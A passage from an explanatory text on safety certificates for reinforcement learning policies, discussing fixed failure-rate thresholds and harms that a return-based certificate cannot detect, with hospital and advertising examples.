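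A fixed threshold also makes the other problems easier to account for, because the analyst can add missing probability, or an allowance for a different population, directly to the failure rate. Two extra percentage points raise a failure rate of 6.5% to 8.5%, whatever the shape of the return distribution.

### Harm that the return leaves out

Both certificates concern the return, so neither covers harm that does not affect it. If a hospital's reward depends only on a patient's condition at discharge, a drug that damages the kidneys a month later can still have a high mean return and a high 5%-quantile. More records, exact bounds or a stricter tail level would not change this. A search for high returns may favour such a drug if it gives better results at discharge.

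Thomas's advertising experiment is a milder example. He explains that a user's total lifetime clicks are a better measure than the click rate, because policies can lead to different numbers of visits. His simulator gave every user exactly ten visits, which made the two measures equivalent. The certificate therefore could not have detected a policy that increased clicks at first but made people stop visiting the site.

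The hospital could extend the follow-up period or record kidney damage as a separate harm with its own limit, but only if someone suspects the problem and measures it. Corrupted data can also defeat a safety test, a risk that Ozisik and Thomas examined in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020).
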